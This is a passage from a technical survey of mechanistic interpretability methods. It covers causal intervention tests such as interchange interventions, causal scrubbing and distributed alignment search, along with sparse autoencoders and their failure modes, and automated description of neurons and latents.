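*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) shows how interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) differs from ordinary accuracy. A small network computed the logical "and" of two inputs correctly in all four cases, but its IIA was only 81.25%. Testing two variables on 16 ordered pairs of inputs gave 32 swaps, and the network's output differed from the causal model's on six of them.

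### Swaps that should change nothing

Chan and others introduced a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. It replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true, in which case the network should perform as before. In the addition example, the experimenter would replace the activation at L with one from a randomly chosen input with the same x + y, such as (0, 3, 8). The output stays 6 if L holds x + y, but becomes 1 + 11 = 12 if L holds y + z.

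The experimenter also replaces the activations everywhere the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, using activations from any input. This can reveal that L does nothing and another part of the network carries the sum. In that case, replacing L's activations doesn't change the answer, but replacing the other part's makes it wrong. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after all the replacements.

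Scrubbing is less likely to catch hypotheses that claim too much detail. Suppose someone claims that L holds x and y as separate numbers, when it holds only their sum. The replacement would come from an input with the same x and y, and therefore the same sum, so the wrong claim would pass. Interchange interventions have the same weakness, because importing x and y separately has the same effect on the output as importing x + y.

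### Learning which subspace to swap

Early work looked for each variable in its own set of neurons, and researchers had to try the possible sets one by one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a simple example where this fails. Their network computes "and" with two neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

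h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. This is correct for all four inputs. Suppose the hypothesis is that h₁ holds the first input. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), so the swap should turn the answer from false to true. The source gives h₁ = 0.60 and the base gives h₂ = 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, and the network still answers "false".

The network does encode the first input, but along a direction that combines both neurons, since 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁. Swapping the value along that direction raises the sum to 1.88 and changes the answer to "true". The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, and swapping along this direction undoes the rotation.

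Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions. For a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

which imports the source's value along v and leaves everything at right angles to v alone. For larger subspaces, DAS rotates the whole activation, swaps a block of the rotated coordinates for each variable, and rotates back. It adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the network's output after a swap matches the causal model's, while the network's own parameters stay fixed. The researcher still chooses the layer and the number of dimensions to swap.

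Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that takes four objects and reports whether (w = x) = (y = z), that is, whether the two pairs are both equal or both unequal. They hypothesised that the network first works out whether each pair is equal. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. These scores come from the pairs used for training, and the DAS score is the best of three runs.

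They also tested rival algorithms. One that only copied the first object scored about 0.5, which is chance. Another, which computed only the left equality before the final step, scored 0.90 in the same layer and 0.99 in a network twice as wide. A network that computes both equalities also computes the left one, so more than one algorithm can score high. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw the general lesson that an intervention supports claims about its effects under the conditions tested, and that showing that no other explanation fits (identifiability) takes further evidence.

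Geiger and colleagues used a second rotation to search inside a subspace and find out whether it holds a result or only the inputs used to compute it. In the equality network, they could not find the identity of the first object within the subspace for the left equality (IIA 0.51), so the network seems to represent the relation itself. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the second search recovered the identities of the two words with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, so the subspace was storing the words, although the first score alone would have supported the conclusion that it stored the relation between them.

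A final control applied DAS to a network with random weights. The search achieved nothing when there were few neurons, but the IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. Geiger and colleagues take this as a sign that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure. I would claim only that the result holds for small networks, and that a good score is weaker evidence as the search space grows.

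### A pathway that is normally dormant

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a learned direction can produce the predicted effect through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third unit carries the number. The first varies with x but is disconnected from the output, and the second could affect the output but is dormant (always 0). Suppose the base is 1, the source is 5, and we swap along (0.71, 0.71, 0), a direction that leaves out the third unit. Because this direction combines the first two units, the variation in the first activates the second. The hidden activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same output that swapping the third unit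 would give.

They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should name the person who receives something. After "Anna and Paul sat down to eat, and Paul passed the salt to", for example, the right answer is "Anna". Wang and others had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers use the signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little.

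Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction for the position signal in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They swapped values between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | In the layer 8 MLP | In the residual stream |
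|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP's compression step turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal activation cannot affect anything downstream. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions. Swapping the entire MLP activation, which should transfer the signal if the MLP carried it, slightly strengthened the original preference. The residual stream has no directions that every later part ignores, so the test there removed the component of the learned direction that the three main name-copying heads do not use, and the direction's effect hardly changed.

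Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test sentences had new names, objects and templates. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices. They saw the same pattern in factual recall, where learned directions in GPT-2 XL's MLPs could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of these directions.

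Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the test to the third hidden unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the number. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with the remainder alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20% of the full effect, so the correct answer would fail the test.

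This calculation leaves the remainder at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues define the swap with a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length brings the output back to 5. But the rescaled test doesn't reject the dormant pathway either, because the remainder also points along (0, 2, 1), the only direction that affects the output. So we can't tell from this small network whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. GPT-2's MLP is a better place to judge the test because its output depends on hundreds of directions.

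Wu and colleagues also argue that a network's activations need not avoid dimensions that later parts ignore. They see a direction with a large disconnected part as a normal result of how the network distributes information. They note that the swaps in GPT-2's MLP changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of the original sentences right, and they interpret this as a failure to find any structure. By comparison, *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which used DAS on the language model Alpaca, found IIA values of around 85% even on unfamiliar kinds of input.

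I find this last point persuasive against reporting the MLP direction as a successful alignment. It doesn't fully answer Makelov and colleagues, who chose a graded measure because several components can share a signal, so one may matter without changing the answer by itself. A low score also can't explain the factual recall results, where the swaps did change the answer. The remaining disagreement is partly about the aim. If the aim is to know how the network handles ordinary inputs, a pathway that is active only during a swap is the wrong answer, and swapping the whole component is an easy way to check for this problem.

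### When the map can be any function

DAS uses rotations, which are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction the test becomes empty. Their theorem allows any reversible map between a layer's activations and a new set of coordinates, and makes five assumptions:

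1. The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, a perfect alignment exists between the network and any algorithm for the task. Roughly, if each input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can recover the input from the activation and compute any variable in the algorithm. After a swap, it can select an activation that leads to the required output, so the map itself performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

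The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn it, using small reversible networks as maps. On the equality task, rotations had scored well in the first layer and poorly in the third. The non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer, so the scores no longer indicated where the network keeps its equality variables. The most complex maps also achieved over 80% IIA on a network with random weights. The algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attributed to the maps being too small. The theorem holds for any algorithm, but they did not achieve this in practice.

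A repeat of the experiment used indirect object identification and Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. The hypothesised algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size tested, although these models cannot do the task. In the model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage of training. A linear map did well only as the model learned the task.

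This seems to favour linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to agree, though they cannot justify the preference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. Restricting the search to rotations also assumes that the variables occupy flat subspaces at right angles to one another. If a network stores a variable in a curved form, the search will fail and the researcher may reject an algorithm that the network does run. Searching over sets of neurons makes the stronger assumption that the variables occupy separate neurons.

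Researchers have not agreed on how to weigh a map's complexity against its score. Powerful probes raise the same difficulty, because they can learn a task that the network never performs, and some of the same precautions help. One is to run the search on a network with random weights, and another is to test the maps on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the maps on separate sets of names, the IIA on the test set was low, so the maps had learned something about particular names. But testing on new material would not have detected the dormant pathway in GPT-2, which worked on new names and templates.

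### Having to list the candidates first

All these tests require someone to propose an algorithm first. Each candidate needs its own causal model and its own set of swaps, and the search has to cover several layers and subspace sizes. If the true algorithm isn't among the candidates, a wrong one that shares some of its variables may still score well. Researchers have proposed competing algorithms even for modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock). It is hard to see how anyone would write down a complete candidate for predicting the next word of ordinary text.

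Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call proposing candidate algorithms "highly ad hoc" and suggest the smaller question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, without stating what it is. For each network, they make variants by altering parts that don't contribute to the task, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether the network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. They measure similarity by how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. The resulting score, called congruity, is 0 if the network's own variant is always closer and 1 if each is closer equally often, in which case the two networks count as equivalent.

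Congruity was first tested on networks whose algorithms were known. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The test used transformers built by hand for six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the measure also reflects partial resemblance between algorithms.

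Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes perform indirect object identification in similar ways, and that Pythia models resemble each other but differ from GPT-2. Congruity scores fit this pattern, averaging 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models and 0.13 between the two families, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to particular GPT-2 models. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a large one.

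To make the variants for this experiment, though, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits to identify the irrelevant parts of each model. For a task that nobody has studied, someone would have to find the circuit first. The similarity measure is also linear, so the method makes an assumption much like the one behind DAS. Finding that two networks match also doesn't explain either network until someone works out what one of them does.

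## Splitting activations into parts without labels

In bottom-up work, the researcher runs the network on a large body of text and records a layer's activation at every token. The researcher then uses a general procedure, which requires no list of candidates, to express all these activations as combinations of one fixed set of directions.

The recorded activations form a table A with one row for each token and one column for each of the layer's d dimensions. Most procedures look for two tables whose product comes close to it:

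A ≈ ZD

Each row of D is a direction, and each row of Z gives the amount of each direction in one activation. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) writes the main unsupervised methods in this form and shows that they differ only in their constraints on Z and D, each of which amounts to an assumption about concepts.

| Method | Constraint | What it assumes |
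|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Each activation uses exactly one direction | Concepts exclude one another |
| Orthogonal factorisation, as in PCA | All directions are at right angles | Concepts do not overlap |
| Non-negative factorisation | Z and D contain no negative numbers | Concepts add up and never cancel |
| Archetypal analysis | Every direction is a weighted average of real activations | Concepts lie among the data |
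| Sparse autoencoder | An encoder computes Z, and few of its entries are active at once | Few concepts occur together |

### Why PCA and factorisation run out of directions

A layer with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so PCA can return at most d components. In the earlier example, three features share two dimensions, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the features occur one at a time and equally often, the activations vary by the same amount in every direction of the plane, and PCA returns an arbitrary pair of perpendicular axes. No two of the features are perpendicular, so at most one axis can match a feature.

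Dropping the requirement that directions be at right angles does not by itself let a factorisation identify more than d directions. With d directions, the error can already be zero, because the factorisation can give each dimension its own direction and set Z equal to A. Adding more directions cannot reduce the error, and infinitely many choices of them fit equally well. Sharkey and colleagues cite this limit as a key reason the field moved to sparse dictionary learning, which also requires each activation to use only a few directions.

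### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a network with two layers. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, and σ is a function that removes negative values and keeps most entries at zero. The simplest choice for σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Each entry of z is the value of one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction in the dictionary.

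Training adjusts both layers to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the latents' values, and α sets its weight. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could halve every latent and double every direction, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Suppose the encoder reads along the three directions above, with no biases. When only one feature is present, ReLU sets the other two latents to zero and the decoder reconstructs the activation exactly. The SAE can therefore recover each of the three features from a two-dimensional activation when it occurs alone. When the first two features occur together, their latents are too small, as before, and the reconstruction is only half as long as the activation. This SAE therefore relies on features rarely occurring together,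 as superposition does.

The L1 penalty makes latent values smaller than the strengths of the features they represent. If a single feature is present with strength s, the best value z for its latent minimises (s − z)² + αz, which gives z = s − α/2. With α = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets a value of 0.9. Two popular variants avoid this. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each activation. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and passes on any value above it unchanged.

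The researcher still has to choose the layer, the training text, the degree of sparsity and the number of latents. The method does not determine how many latents to use. Sharkey and colleagues note that larger and sparser dictionaries reduce the error, but that in the limit they assign one latent to every data point, which explains nothing.

### Transcoders, crosscoders and parameter decomposition

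An SAE shows what a layer contains but not how the network computed it. A transcoder has the same two-layer design, but its output must match the activation of the next layer, so its latents describe a step of computation. A crosscoder can read and reconstruct many layers at once, so one latent can represent a feature that persists through the residual stream, whereas separate SAEs might represent it again at every layer. Using one latent this way assumes that whatever appears in several layers together is a single feature.

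Sharkey and colleagues object that all these methods split the activations that enter and leave a network's mechanisms, while the parameters implement the mechanisms themselves. Parameter decomposition splits the parameters. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler ones,

W = W₁ + W₂ + …

and looks for a sum in which each input needs only a few of the terms. For example, a matrix that copies one direction and reverses another is the sum of a copying matrix and a reversing matrix, and an input along the first direction needs only the copying one. The method still assumes sparsity, but of mechanisms instead of features.

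### When sparsity hides a feature

Suppose a layer represents "animal" by the direction a and "dog" by the direction b, both of length 1 and at right angles. A text about a cat has the activation a. A text about a dog has the activation a + b, because every dog is an animal. Compare two dictionaries:

| | {a, b} | {a, (a + b)/√2} |
|---|---|---|
| Latents for a cat text | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Latents for a dog text | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
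| L1 cost of a dog text | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Training favors the second dictionary because it has the same error and a lower penalty. Its first latent looks like a latent for animals because it fires on cats and horses, but it does not fire on dogs. A TopK SAE has the same problem, because with k = 1 only the second dictionary can reconstruct the activation for the dog text.

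Chanin and others (2024) described feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some inputs that have a more specific latent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention a latent for words that start with L, which may not fire on "lion" when the autoencoder also has a latent for that word. Anyone who used the general latent to detect words starting with L would miss the words that have their own latents.

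Absorption depends on how the two features occur together. If "dog" could occur without "animal", the second dictionary would have to build b by subtracting a, which is impossible because latents cannot be negative. The same problem arises if "dog" is ever stronger than "animal", since the activation a + 2b would require a coefficient of −1 on a. If "dog" is weaker, absorption is partial. For a + 0.5b, the "animal" latent fires at half strength, and the sparsity penalty is 1.21 instead of 1.5.

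A related problem is feature splitting, in which several specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one general latent from a smaller one. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) tracked this across TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents for two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for the prefix "a" fired on 96% of inputs with the prefix "ab" and 88% of those with "ap". In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on only 24% and 34%, and "ab" and "ap" had their own latents. The new "ab" latent's direction was approximately 0.85 times the largest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction, much like the mixture (a + b)/√2.

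The general latent came back in still larger dictionaries. The dip also disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents per input as the largest ones had. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too tight a sparsity limit. If this also holds for ordinary language models, a researcher can reduce splitting by allowing more active latents, but would need to know in advance how many features a typical input contains.

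### What shape a feature can have

A ReLU latent fires when a weighted sum of the activations, plus a bias, is positive, so it fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose neutral, mildly rude and very rude texts have the values 0, 1 and 3 along some direction. A latent that depends only on this direction can't fire on the mildly rude texts alone, because if it fires at 1, it also fires at 0 or 3.

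In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out which kinds of concepts three types of SAE are suited to finding. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. TopK SAEs suit concepts that differ in angle. Because they use the same number of latents for every activation, they also suit concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions.

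They then built artificial data that broke these assumptions. They scored each latent by F1, which combines the share of its firings that are on the concept with the share of the concept's examples it fires on, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster of points that a flat boundary could separate, but no more than 0.5 on a cluster that it could not. In another test, five clusters occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. A TopK SAE's error on a cluster fell below 20% of the cluster's variance only when k was greater than the cluster's dimension, so any small k reconstructed the higher-dimensional clusters poorly. The other types adapted the number of active latents to the cluster, and their error stayed below 20% nearly everywhere.

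Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE without these two restrictions, called SpaDE. Its latents respond to the distance between the activation and a learned point, and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, and on the image network DINOv2 they matched a few picture classes perfectly. But SpaDE also makes an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and it sometimes divided one cluster into two. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that no single design is best for every network.

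Some features need more than one direction. Engels and others showed in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and do the same for the months. If day t sits at (cos 2πt/7, sin 2πt/7), its value along any one direction rises for part of the week and falls for the rest, so no single latent can track the day. An SAE could use a few latents that together span the plane, or give each stretch of the circle its own latent.

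Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how SAEs represent such curves in practice. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. For each curved concept, such as days, years, colours or temperatures, they added the most useful latents one by one and measured how much of the curve the group could rebuild. The fit kept improving well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions the curve occupies. For years, most of the SAEs had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that encoded the decade. A researcher who looked at just one of these latents would see no sign that the model arranges the years in order.

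The curves affect the model's behaviour. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

As a partial remedy, they grouped latents after training by how often they fire together or exclude one another, correcting for how often each latent fires overall. This recovered the curves for temperature, colour and political bias, and found one that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Grouping by the angle between directions did not work, because latents that cover different parts of a curve can point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues call the procedure a workaround because many latents respond to more than one thing, which blurs the groups.

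### How much depends on the random start

An SAE's training starts from random parameters, which depend on a number called the seed. If a network had one correct set of features and SAEs found it, SAEs trained with different seeds should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this with two TopK SAEs on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because latents have no natural order, they used an algorithm to match each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

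Only 42% of the latents were shared across seeds, and for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B the figure was 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained with different seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear meanings, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains a single SAE will therefore miss interpretable latents that would have appeared with another seed.

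Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. SAEs with the L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. This agrees with earlier work, which found that small L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give the list of features that the model truly uses.

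Two SAEs can find the same information even when their overlap is low. Suppose one dictionary has the three directions from before, 120 degrees apart, and another has the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. The best match for every direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the dictionaries share no directions by the 0.7 standard, even though each can rebuild every point in the plane.

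Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar when they trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. For each latent in one SAE, they estimated how often a similar direction appeared in the others, and the average was about 75%. This is well above the figures of Paulo and Belrose, who used other models and larger dictionaries and also required the encoders to match. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. As a group, they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, which suggests that the SAEs divide that region in different ways.

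To compare how much stable and unstable latents matter, the experimenters switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents fire less often. Switching off the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. However, these results are averages over ordinary text, so a latent that matters a great deal in one rare situation would have little effect on them.

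Gerasimov and colleagues suggest fixing this by pooling the latents from several seeds, removing near-duplicates, building a new SAE from the ones that reappear most often, and training it briefly. The result explained almost as much of the variance as an ordinary SAE. Others have tried tying the dictionary to real activations, or training on text the model generated. These methods make the results more reproducible, but even a perfectly reproducible dictionary can divide a circle into arbitrary pieces. Bhalla and colleagues expect curved features to cause instability, since different sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well.

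### What the training text and the error leave out

Training does not push an SAE to learn a latent for something that never occurs in its training text. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study by Kissane and others in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text in chat format did. The model could refuse such requests in both cases, so anyone who searched only the first kind of SAE for a refusal latent could easily have concluded that the model lacked this ability.

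Peng and colleagues measured how much dictionaries vary with their training data. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, one of which excluded all text derived from Wikipedia. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in one SAE had a match in another. For PCA, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero. SAEs therefore depend on their training data much less than PCA does, but in most comparisons a large part of the dictionary still changed.

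SAEs also fail to reproduce part of every activation. The usual test replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how much worse the model predicts text. When Gao and others tested a dictionary of 16 million latents this way, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. In GPT-2 Small, reconstructions reduced performance on a task by 10% when the SAE was trained on data for that task, and by 40% when it was trained on general text.

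Engels and others found that a linear formula can predict much of an SAE's error from the activation itself. This suggests that SAEs systematically leave out certain structures, which matters more than random noise would. Some researchers add an "error node" to their analysis to hold whatever the SAE missed. This keeps the calculation correct, but everything in that node remains unexplained.

Squared error also gives more weight to features that cause large variation in the activations, and these may not be the ones that matter most. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two properties of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly non-linear. The network learned both perfectly. In the layer just before the output, where both properties have the same role, the linear property accounted for over 50% of the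 variance and the non-linear one for about 5%. The leading principal components clearly showed the linear property and almost nothing of the non-linear one.

This is partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned early take up more of the variance. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap. A non-linear property can also take several forms that no linear transformation converts into one another, which spreads its variance over more dimensions.

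Lampinen and colleagues tested PCA and other standard analyses but not SAEs. The same concern probably applies to SAEs, because their loss also measures squared error. Leaving out a feature with 5% of the variance adds a tenth as much error as leaving out one with 50%. Bhalla and colleagues analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. That is a reasonable standard, but an SAE could meet it and still miss the hard property in this network entirely.

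### The case for a fixed set of features

Peng and colleagues argue that language models have a definite set of basic features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a large fixed dictionary and that the features occur in rich enough combinations. They prove that any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must use at least 2K directions for some activations. They compare this to a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents one word for the pair. The word is useful for describing the two together, but not for describing a tree on its own.

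According to a second theorem, a dictionary too small to hold every feature should recover the most common ones first if the sparsity is right. A small SAE's latents should therefore mostly reappear in larger SAEs. In the experiments, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. On this view, dictionaries differ partly because each has room for only some of the features.

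This is good evidence against the claim that SAE latents are arbitrary. It does not show that the model computes with the persistent directions, since common patterns in text could lead every SAE to make the same divisions. The first theorem also assumes that features are linear, and its requirement of rich combinations fails when one concept implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". For such cases, Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result about when each feature is active, which does not determine the feature's direction. All their experiments used embedding models, so it is not yet clear how far the results apply to the layers of a model that generates text.

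### Labels as another constraint

Rocchi and colleagues extend the formula A ≈ ZD to supervised methods. In a concept bottleneck model, which makes its decisions through a layer of named concepts, each concept also has a direction, and the amount of each concept is never negative. A bottleneck model and an SAE therefore each define a cone, the set of activations formed by adding non-negative amounts of the dictionary's directions. Human labels or a ready-made list of concepts determine the bottleneck model's cone, while the reconstruction error and the sparsity rule determine the SAE's.

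The two methods are not quite as similar as this makes them sound. A bottleneck model has to predict its labels correctly but does not have to rebuild the activation, so it can ignore most of what the layer contains. What they have in common is the form of the answer, and this allows a direct comparison. Given a labelled concept's direction v, one can look for a few SAE directions d₁, d₂, … and non-negative amounts such that v ≈ α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …

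Rocchi and colleagues tested SAEs against labelled directions in image networks. They measured coverage, the share of the labelled directions that an SAE could rebuild. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures, a trained SAE had a coverage of 0.17, while an untrained one with random directions had 0.87, because random directions can be combined to rebuild almost any direction. A second measure ranked the two correctly. The trained SAE's latents explained 71% of the variance in the concept scores, compared with 32% for the random SAE's.

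Rocchi and colleagues then varied the settings of TopK SAEs. Larger dictionaries and more active latents improved coverage and made the concept scores easier to predict, but the individual directions matched the labelled concepts less well. The best compromise was a dictionary about twice the size of the layer, much smaller than is usual for language models. They treat the labelled concepts as a partial check on whether an SAE has found something plausible, not as the truth. But if researchers use this check to choose the sparsity and dictionary size, human concepts shape the dictionary before anyone interprets its latents.

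## From unlabelled parts to an account of the computation

A trained SAE is a numbered list of directions. To learn from one of its latents, a researcher has to describe in words when it fires, then find out what the network does with it. This work reintroduces human concepts, which the decomposition left out.

### Describing one part

Researchers usually describe a part by looking for what the inputs that activate it most have in common. In 2023, Bills and others had GPT-4 describe every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL this way. To score each description, they gave a second language model, the simulator, only the description and a passage of text, and had it predict how active the neuron is at each token (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*). The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

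Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. A neuron can score low because it has no single meaning, because the description is poor, or because the simulator makes bad predictions from a good description. Feldhus and Kopf point out that high scores are ambiguous too, since they may reflect the simulator's own skill at matching patterns.

A simpler test mixes passages that activate the part with passages that do not, and asks a language model which ones fit the description. How hard the test is depends on the passages that do not activate the part. Suppose a latent fires only on Spanish and its description is "text in a Romance language". If the mix contains 12 Spanish and 12 English passages, the model can use the description to pick the right 12, for a perfect F1 score of 1. If the other 12 passages are French and Italian instead, the model picks all 24, half of them wrongly,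 and F1 falls to 0.67.

### One neuron with several meanings

The choice of text also affects which description people write. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear description and had no reason to doubt it.

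To see how common this was, the experimenters had two annotators examine sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction, and some were random draws. The annotators did not know which kind of set they had. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random draws. Across four text collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

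The result for random directions is the most worrying, because there was no reason to expect those directions to mean anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the ten furthest along any direction are likely to be close together and resemble one another. Each text collection also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction in one collection have little in common with those in another.

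Some meanings did extend beyond the top ten. For about a quarter of the neuron-word pairs examined, the word became steadily more or less frequent within a collection as the neuron's activation rose. But only 7.4% of the pairs showed such a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia question-answering set.

The study used one activation per sentence from BERT's final layer, so its percentages may not apply to SAE latents, which are inactive on most text. But researchers usually describe latents from the examples that activate them most, as the study did, and the remedy Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, testing a description on several collections of text, takes little effort.

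### Agents that try to break a description

A stricter approach uses texts written to prove the description wrong. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system of language-model agents that keeps several rival descriptions of the same latent. For each description, an agent writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 matched texts that should not, and runs them through the network. The system then scores the description on seven measures and revises it where it scored worst.

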